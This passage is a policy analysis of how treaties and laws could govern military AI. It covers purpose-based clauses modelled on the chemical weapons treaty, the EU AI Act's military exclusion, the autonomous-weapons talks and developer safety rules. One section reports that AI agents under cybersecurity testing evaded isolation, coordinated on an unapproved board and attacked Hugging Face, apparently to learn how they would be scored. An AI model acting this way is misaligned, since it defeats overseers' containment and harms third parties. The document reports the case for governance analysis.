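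A defence ministry then installs the same model to draft transport requests, which paragraph 3(c) permits. A staff officer pastes in a list of enemy positions and asks which to strike first. That is also legal if a person decides on each strike. The clause would apply to the chatbot only if someone let it launch attacks by itself or used it to help shut down a city's water supply.

So the clause would hardly restrict general-purpose models. This would benefit civilian users but disappoint anyone who hoped to keep chatbots out of war.

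### A model fine-tuned on targeting data

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Few civilians need software for that, so an inspector who found the dataset's images in a developer's training data could reasonably conclude that the model was for military use.

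The rule would still allow some military uses. An intelligence analyst could use the model to count warships in a harbour, and a missile crew could use it to suggest a target for an officer to approve. A missile that used the model to choose a ship and attack it without an officer's approval would be illegal. The model's weights could be the same in all three cases, so the missile's control software, its test records and the crew's instructions would be better evidence of a violation.

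An army could also change the software after the inspection. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a government can update software quickly and on a large scale, far more easily than it can build more missiles or enrichment plants. They consider inspections a weak solution until someone solves this problem, such as through continuous monitoring or functions built into the hardware.

### An agent built for cyberattack

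Suppose a security company builds an agent that looks for flaws in a network, writes code to exploit them and breaks in. A power company hires the security company to test its defences with the agent. Paragraph 3(b) allows this, and the signed contract, the list of computers to test and the final report to the owner are good evidence of the purpose. A government that points the same agent at a foreign power grid to cause a blackout breaks the rule.

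Spying falls between these cases. The clause does not ban it, but an agent that has secretly entered a power company's network to copy documents may also be able to switch off the power later, and the intruder's purpose may not be clear until the power goes out.

Investigators can sometimes infer purpose earlier. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of energy, water and transport organisations in the United States. The agencies concluded from the targets and the hackers' behaviour that the hackers were preparing to cause disruption, not just spying. China denied involvement. The clause would need this kind of inference, but this one came from a rival's intelligence services, and no neutral inspectorate had checked it.

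AI companies' records of what users ask may provide better evidence. According to Tech Policy Press's *The world has arms control regimes but AI companies are not answering*, some AI company staff already do much the same work as treaty verification officers, but they answer to a board and a chief executive rather than to governments.

### A counterpart to "types and quantities"

Under the chemical treaty, intent is judged partly by whether the types and quantities of a chemical fit its stated purpose. The illustrative clause uses four substitutes for types and quantities.

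Fine-tuning data is most useful for identifying the kind of organization a model is meant for. Pictures of destroyers' radars suggest a navy, and patient records suggest a hospital. But the data seldom shows whether a military use is prohibited, and an army can skip fine-tuning if a general model is good enough.

**Permissions and tools** determine what a system can do with its answers. If a planning assistant has permission to send firing commands, its stated purpose is hard to believe. Such a mismatch is probably the closest match to a government saying that its stockpile of tear-gas shells is for its police, although permissions, unlike shells, take only minutes to change.

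**Connection to weapons** is slower to change, and it is the strongest evidence for applying the ban on killing without a human decision. It doesn't help with cyberattacks, because an agent needs only an ordinary network connection to carry one out.

**Scale of use** is the natural match for quantity, and it is the weakest of the four. Suppose 3 million defence staff each send 20 office requests a day, at 1,000 tokens per request. The servers then process

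$$3 \times 10^6 \times 20 \times 1{,}000 = 6 \times 10^{10} \text{ tokens a day}.$$

If the same servers also assess 1,000 targets a day at 100,000 tokens each, the total rises by $10^8$ tokens, or less than 0.2 percent. An inspector who misjudged the office work by 1 percent would be off by six times the number of tokens used for targeting.

Quantity works as a test for chemicals partly because some poisons have hardly any peaceful use. Under the convention's text, as published by the OPCW, a chemical weapons factory can include a plant that makes an unlisted chemical if the country has no permitted use for more than 1 tonne of it a year. No comparable figure exists for a general AI model, because no amount of it is too much for peaceful use.

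### The case for the clause

A rule about purpose can outlast the technology it was written for. In 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas, and in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters instead. Scharre and Lamberth cite this loophole and argue that early rules on new weapons work better when they focus on a weapon's purpose rather than technical details that may change. The illustrative clause mentions no chip, model size or training method, so it would still apply if developers replaced today's language models with something else.

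For the same reason, *Regulating new tools of warfare*, by the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, recommends the chemical treaty's focus on use and intent. It compares this approach to the demand for "meaningful human control" over weapons, which also avoids having to define and ban particular AI systems.

The clause would also leave civilian developers alone. JD.com's delivery planners would not need a licence, and nobody would have to keep adjusting a threshold as computers and training methods improved. If evidence of a forbidden use emerged, governments could immediately treat it as a violation, as they did with chlorine in Syria.

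No new clause is needed for weapons that other treaties already ban. Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI* points out that using AI to develop chemical weapons would in principle already violate the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### The case against it

Using a model for one purpose does not use it up, whereas a cylinder of chlorine that goes to a waterworks cannot also go into a bomb. One copy of a model on one server can answer a nurse's question and rank targets for an air strike within the same minute, so the copy may have no single purpose. The clause would have to apply to each use, which brings back the problem of observing uses that leave no trace.

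Governments also want most of what military AI does. In *Stepping back from the brink*, the political scientist Sauer favours binding rules on autonomous weapons but explains that their military value makes them hard to give up, especially when arms control is in general decline. By contrast, many armies had come to regard gas as a clumsy weapon long before governments banned it completely.

Dasdan rejects the comparison with chemicals because he thinks the civilian and military uses of chemistry can be at least partly separated, unlike those of AI. Chlorine is a counterexample, because waterworks and bomb-makers use the same substance. A better argument for his conclusion is that a chlorine bomb leaves physical evidence, including a cylinder, a crater and victims with recognisable symptoms, while a decision made by software may leave only a log that the army controls.

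Gupta and Reddie try to solve the problem of proving intent by defining AI weaponisation as either the intentional use of a system to cause harm or gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or the system's immediate capability to do so. A model that can design new pathogens, or write code to exploit unknown software flaws, would count as weaponised regardless of its developer's intent. A crop-monitoring model would not count if it needed substantial retraining to recognise military targets.

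This makes the rule easier to test but gives up much of the chemical treaty's advantage. Software companies want models that can find unknown flaws for them to repair, and those models would also count as weaponised under this definition. The allowance for retraining is also less generous than it looks, because fine-tuning has become so cheap.

### The EU's prohibited practices

The EU's AI Act already bans some uses of AI by purpose. As adopted in 2024, it prohibits eight practices, including some kinds of social scoring, building facial-recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet, and inferring people's emotions at work or school. These bans have applied since February 2025. A company that violates them can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

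The rule on emotion recognition depends on whom the software analyses and why, because the same software can have both permitted and prohibited uses. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a call centre may not use voice analysis to track whether its employees are angry, but this rule does not stop it from using the same kind of software on its customers. Employers may also use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons.

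The Act also avoids some arguments about intent because its ban on harmful manipulation covers systems with either "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour. A treaty could borrow that wording, though it would apply only after the harm had begun.

A regulator enforcing the Act can demand a company's documents, and an employee who suspects a breach can complain. A government that suspected a rival's army of breaking a similar rule would have neither advantage. The Act exempts purely military systems, so it does not test the purpose rule where it would be hardest to enforce.

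### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that includes the protocol on blinding lasers. The talks concern weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention, a narrow set of functions that excludes most military AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has pressed for rules since 2021, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. In August it published a working paper on what a binding agreement should contain (ICRC, 2026).

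In September 2026 an expert group agreed on a "set of elements" for a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries then proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to turn these into a draft protocol (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A Peruvian ambassador suggested a slower timetable, with a draft by 2028. Support looked broad. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Halfway through the review conference in Geneva that November, campaigners counted 98 countries in favour of a binding agreement (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

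The conference works by consensus, however, and Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. On 21 November the delegates promised instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and notes that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures would be binding.

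This is discouraging for the illustrative clause, because its ban on killing without a human decision addresses much the same issue. More than a decade of talks has produced a list of elements but no treaty, and two of the countries with the most to give up are among the least willing to accept one. Because the talks require consensus, a single opponent can block agreement. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as other governments did when they banned landmines and cluster munitions, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties.

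### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China have agreed, at least in words, on one forbidden purpose for AI, which is deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported that Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for humans to control that decision when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022.

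These statements work like a narrow purpose-based ban. They do not restrict any model or chip, and they leave armed forces free to use AI elsewhere, including in attack-warning systems. That freedom matters because a president with ten minutes to decide might rely heavily on a computer's assessment of whether missiles were coming.

Neither country can check the other's promise. Scharre and Lamberth cite limits on AI in nuclear command as an example of a rule that an adversary probably could not verify. The promise may hold anyway, since a leader has strong reasons not to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons, whatever the other side does. Drones are different because an army that removes the human from the decision to strike may gain speed and keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio links.

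### A wide ban with a shorter inspected list

The chemical treaty combines its wide ban with schedules that guide inspections. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) similarly suggest combining a wide-scope framework convention for AI with specific obligations on issues where governments already agree.

Several proposals could supply items for such a list. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would put some AI chips and infrastructure under international supervision, whatever their owners use them for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global chip registry and cites the chemical treaty as one of its inspirations. Gupta and Reddie would test models and other systems for specific dangerous skills. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that governments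 worried about swarms of small armed drones could ban all small armed drones, regardless of their software, because outsiders can see a drone but not its algorithm.

| Possible entry | What governments would declare | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Large computing clusters | Chips and training runs above a threshold | Small models for weapons |
| Models with dangerous skills | Results of tests such as writing working cyberattacks | Secret models, and models that hide their skills in tests |
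| Weapons that can fire on a computer's decision | Types, numbers and the steps for human approval | Software changes after a visit |
| Small armed drones | Numbers, whatever software they run | Civilian drones that someone arms later |

The list would give inspectors regular work and a record to compare with later evidence. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier models. But much of what the wide ban is meant to prevent would never appear on the list. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukraine uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200. A threshold low enough to cover those would also cover many civilian devices.

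Keeping the list up to date would also be difficult. Uppsala University (2026) proposes an inspectorate, modelled on the OPCW, to monitor electricity grids, chip exports and patterns in cloud use. It warns that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspection rules would need constant revision. After the Salisbury poisoning in March 2018, the OPCW's members took until November 2019 to agree to list the nerve agent, even though no member blocked the change.

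Governments also no longer routinely agree to inspections. A separate Uppsala University analysis (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) calls proposals for an international agreement on the use of AI to make biological weapons "disconnected from reality". If an agreement is too ambitious even for a purpose that nearly every government has already renounced, an inspected list for ordinary military AI is very unlikely.

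## Whether civilian versus military is the right line for AI rules

Most governments have left military purposes out of their AI rules. The EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI convention and the UN's new scientific panel all cover civilian AI only, and diplomats discuss military AI in separate meetings. This saves negotiators from writing a clause on forbidden military purposes. But many of the models are the same in civilian and military use, and so are some of the dangers.

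### What the exclusions say

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, left this wording in place. The exclusion depends on the purpose, not the user, so it also covers a private contractor working for an army. If the army lends its image-analysis software to a rescue service after a flood, the Act applies for as long as the rescuers use it.

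Recital 24 of the EU AI Act gives two reasons for excluding military AI. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member country, and international law is a better framework for AI that armed forces use in fighting. Both reasons concern who has the authority to make the rules, not whether military AI is a different technology.

Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* reports that negotiators settled the Act's national security exclusion in the final stages of their talks. It also points out that national security is hard to distinguish from public security. For example, the Act may not apply to an intelligence officer who searches camera footage for a bomber, even though it applies to a police officer who runs the same search.

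The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries. Its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states that "matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope". Governments also need not apply the convention to national security work, but that work must still respect international law, including human rights. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption and criticises the text as unclear.

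The Council of Europe (2024) says in its explanatory report that the defence wording comes from its statute, which has kept the organisation out of defence matters since 1949, before the term "artificial intelligence" existed.

The UN's military exclusion is the broadest. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts to write yearly scientific assessments of AI, and an annual dialogue where governments discuss them. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) limits both to "the non-military domain" without giving a reason. The exclusion widened during negotiations. An early draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), used "non-military" only to describe an earlier agreement on digital cooperation. The next draft applied the limit to the resolution itself, and the July draft extended it to everything the panel and the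 dialogue do.

| | A system with civilian and military uses | A civilian system that an army adopts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered, apart from the military use | Not covered in the army's hands |
| Council of Europe convention | Covered as far as it serves other purposes | Not covered for defence |
| UN panel and dialogue | Open to study on the civilian side only | Outside their work |

The EU AI Act's military exclusion applies only to AI systems, which are the products that companies build around a model. A company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market has separate duties under the Act. If it sells a frontier model to both the public and an army, it must still test the model and report serious incidents.

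### The military track

*Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2024, "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain", just as the civilian texts do not cover military AI. It affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life, from before design to retirement.

Separating civilian and military AI rules works well for a missile's guidance software, which is military from the start, but badly for Claude or Gemini, because a company has already designed, trained and tested the model for general customers by the time an army adopts it. The resolution on military AI does not clearly cover those early stages, and the UN's civilian bodies cannot discuss what the army does later.

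South Korea and the Netherlands proposed a follow-up resolution in 2025 with more than 60 co-sponsors, according to a United Nations transcript. The Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, and the United Nations lists the opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The United States had supported the 2024 resolution. It now feared an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

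The 2025 resolution led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first such gathering under UN auspices. Its modest mandate was for governments to share their views and for the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, to write a factual summary for the Assembly.

Outside the UN, governments have met since 2023 at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, produced recommendations such as assessing the risks of military AI in more detail. Only 35 of the 80 states signed them, according to the German technology site Heise.

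Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin write in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that international work on the subject grew in breadth and depth in 2025, and they mention the UN Secretary-General's first report on military AI. There are more meetings, but neither the resolutions nor the REAIM recommendations are binding, and the talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a treaty. When an army adopts a civilian model, its use of the model falls outside the binding AI law that exists, at least in Europe, for civilian uses, and there is no binding law specific to military AI to replace it.

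### Reasons to keep the line

The most practical argument for the line is that governments will accept civilian rules more readily if those rules leave their armed forces alone. The 1944 Chicago Convention on aviation, for example, left out state aircraft. The United States and Israel helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, although neither is a member of the organisation. The UN General Assembly adopted the civilian panel and dialogue without a vote, but three months later the United States and Russia opposed a resolution that did little more than arrange a meeting on military AI. They would probably also have opposed a panel that covered both civilian and military AI.

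Leaving out defence removes one reason for governments to refuse AI rules, but it does not guarantee agreement. In November 2026 a UN committee voted on a resolution about the governance of non-military AI, which, according to Kommersant, Russia had drafted. It passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, and the United States and the EU were among those that objected (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). The dispute was partly about how large a role the UN should have.

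A second argument is that armed forces already have rules, so civilian regulators, such as EU officials who check recruitment software, would have little to add. Under the laws of war, an attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid causing civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take feasible precautions. These duties are the same whether an officer chose the target with a map or a language model.

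This is a good reason not to write a second set of rules for air strikes, but a weaker reason to exempt the model from all other rules, because the laws of war do not cover how a company should contain a model during testing or protect its weights from theft. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions also requires many countries to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they use it, but an army may not consider a planning assistant a weapon.

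Military AI also has dangers that civilian AI mostly lacks. The 2024 resolution lists an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. Suppose two rival armies each use AI to interpret the other's movements. One system mistakes an exercise for preparations to attack, so its army moves missiles out of their bases. The other system then interprets this as a sign of attack. Both systems might have passed every test a civilian regulator could devise, because the danger comes from how the two armies react to each other. Hotlines and agreed limits on alert levels, which only defence ministries can negotiate, would help more than a product standard.

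Governments may not want to agree to limits on military AI at the UN, even if they have already accepted similar limits in their own words. In 2025 the General Assembly demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United States and Britain voted against the resolution, although both had already made a similar commitment about decisions to use nuclear weapons.

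### Dangers that start with civilian models

The split between the two tracks leaves a gap, which Boulanin and colleagues describe in their November 2025 report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Diplomats who negotiated the UN's 2024 digital agreement largely left out how people could turn civilian AI into a weapon, because military matters were beyond their remit. The talks on autonomous weapons and the REAIM summits covered only AI developed for military use. A civilian chatbot that helps a terrorist could therefore fall outside both tracks.

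Boulanin and colleagues divide the dangers of civilian AI into three kinds. A person may misuse it, as criminals did in 2025 when they used Claude to steal personal data, choose ransom amounts and write threats. It may cause harm by accident, even while working as its makers intended. Or its spread may upset relations between countries, for instance if openly published models help a weaker army catch up and its rivals react.

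A small group of invited experts rated their concern about misuse from 0 to 5. Nine of 15 gave cyberattacks the highest score, and 14 of 15 gave it to political uses such as surveillance and deception. Only one of 14 gave it to physical attacks. The group is too small to represent experts in general, but its ratings count against drawing the line between civilian and military AI, because governments, companies and criminal gangs can all carry out cyberattacks and political misuse.

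Experts agree less about biological weapons. AI researchers tend to worry that models will supply knowledge an attacker lacks. Biosecurity specialists more often reply that knowledge is only one obstacle, because an attacker also needs money, practical skill and a reason to choose such a difficult weapon. Their point limits what a chatbot's answers can show about the risk of an attack. It doesn't support a military exclusion, because an attacker who overcame the other obstacles could use a civilian model just as well.

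The SIPRI report treated loss of control, in which AI systems evade the people in charge of them, as speculative and highly contested, but one part of it has since become less speculative. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, although OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them from each other. About 700 joined the attack, and their main motive seemed to be finding out how OpenAI would score the test.

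OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The company regained control, so the incident was far from the disaster that some researchers fear. But a civilian company's agents attacked another civilian company during a safety test, and no army, spy agency or criminal had asked them to. A treaty on military AI would not have covered the attack.

Civilian law may not clearly cover OpenAI's agent tests either. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption applies to such tests, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). The Council of Europe's convention also exempts research, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. If the lawyers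 are right, these agents fell outside the Act because OpenAI was still testing them, and their civilian status made no difference.

### When only an army gets the model

A military exclusion can also give a developer a reason to change customers instead of fixing a model. Suppose a company trains a model that is very good at breaking into computers and sometimes ignores its instructions. To sell it to the public in the EU, the company would have to assess and reduce these risks. If it supplies the model only to a defence ministry, the exclusion covers the finished system "with or without modification". The company could also argue that the duties for general-purpose models do not apply because it never put the model on the market.

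An army's copy of a general-purpose model would be as dangerous as the civilian copy. Thieves could steal it, and AI agents running on it could attack a hospital's network by mistake. Secrecy might increase the danger, because outside researchers could not test the model and would not hear about its failures.

The temptation is limited because civilian customers are worth far more to most developers than military ones, and few companies would give up the public market for a contract like Anthropic's with the Pentagon. Because the EU's exclusion includes the word "exclusively", any civilian product based on the model also still falls under the Act. The loophole matters most for models that a company has already decided not to release and for models that a government trains itself.

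### Three alternative lines

One option is for a law to cover AI with dangerous capabilities, whether it is civilian or military. The American executive order of 2023 took this approach when it singled out models that could help make biological weapons, exploit software flaws, deceive the public or copy themselves. A training-compute threshold is a rough substitute for a capability test.

A law could instead regulate effects, such as a break-in or an unlawful killing, regardless of the technology behind them. Unlike a ban on prohibited purposes, this would not require proof of what the model's holder intended. A law could also set safety standards for developers. Anyone who trained a frontier model would then have to assess its risks, contain it during tests, protect its weights and report serious incidents, whoever the customer was.

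The July break-in and the Pentagon's use of Maven, the targeting software that reportedly ran Claude during the war with Iran, show how differently these rules would work.

| Rule based on | The July 2026 break-in | Maven with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian or military use | Civilian AI law applies, unless the research exemption does | Outside AI law; the laws of war apply |
| Dangerous capability | Covers the agents' hacking skills, if someone measures them in time | Covers hacking skills in Claude, but not sorting reports or ranking targets |
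| Effects | Covers the break-in once it has happened | Covers an unlawful strike, with or without AI |
| Developer's safety practice | Covers isolation, monitoring and reporting | Covers tests of Claude before delivery, but not the officers who use it |

Under the capability rule, a regulator has to let somebody test whether a model is dangerous, but the testing can itself be dangerous. In the first case, the agents broke out while OpenAI was measuring their hacking skills. The law therefore also needs rules for the tests. CFG noted in 2024 that developers mostly tested models before release, that there were no internationally accepted standards, and that some abilities appeared only after testing.

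In the second case, the rule would target the wrong skills, because most of those that make Maven useful to an army, such as combining reports, are ordinary office skills. Armed forces would also resist a capability rule that applied to everyone. The Pentagon, for example, would be unlikely to stop using a model for offensive cyber operations because a civilian agency considered it dangerous. It might accept a duty to keep such a model secure.

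Rules based on an AI system's effects are the easiest to apply to both civilian and military uses. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The state does not need to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. If a court sides with the state, other developers will have a strong financial reason to improve their safeguards.

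But a court acts after the damage, which is too late for an engineered pandemic. Effects are also harder to trace in war. Investigators know that a strike hit the school in Minab, but the American armed forces have most of the evidence about why. Whatever part AI played, investigators would need that evidence to decide whether the attackers took feasible precautions.

Rules on safety practice fit the July incident best, because the failures METR found were in isolating and monitoring the agents. These rules would apply before any harm occurred and to every customer's version of the model. Boulanin and colleagues recommend a similar approach, which they call responsible innovation, in which developers look for risks during research and change their designs accordingly. They do not think the industry will do this well enough by itself. Smaller companies told them that dual-use risks were rarely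 a priority, and the large ones have been inconsistent, with some more open about their methods than others. They therefore want governments to pay for independent testing and coordinate it internationally.

Good practice at Anthropic could not have prevented every mistake with Maven. A carefully tested model can still summarise an outdated file, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. The officers who use the software would need their own duties, such as checking how old the information is, and they would need enough time to reject a suggestion.

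Together, the two cases support having separate rules for developing a model and for using it. The risks of training and testing a frontier model are much the same whoever will use it, so exempting military customers at that stage makes little sense. Once an army uses the model in an attack, the laws of war and military procedures matter more than a general AI law, and the distinction between civilian and military becomes useful again. Cyber operations fit this scheme least well, because the skill a developer has to contain during testing is the same one the army wants to use.

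### Amodei's plan and the Manchester Compact

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines a law for frontier laboratories. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside them and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

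These duties fall on the developer, so they would apply to most models before an army obtained them. A 90-day wait would delay a Pentagon version as well as a public one, unless Congress made an exception. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the law covers later military fine-tuning and models that the government trains itself, which make up much of the military work.

If the American government had the power to block training runs, it would be judging the safety of models that its own armed forces want to buy. It has blacklisted Anthropic over the company's limits on military use. An official under pressure to keep ahead of China might approve a risky training run because the Pentagon needed the result. Outside testers would offer some protection, but only if they could publish their findings or at least report them to Congress.

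On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

Human oversight matters as much for a missile as for a chatbot, so a compact could apply that principle to both. Defence ministries would find disclosure and independent checks much harder to accept. In late November the Pentagon had not released even its own findings on the Minab strike. The G20 also includes the United States and Russia, both of which voted against the UN's 2025 resolution on military AI. Britain could probably win more support by leaving defence out, but then the promise that humans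 will always keep control would not cover weapons.
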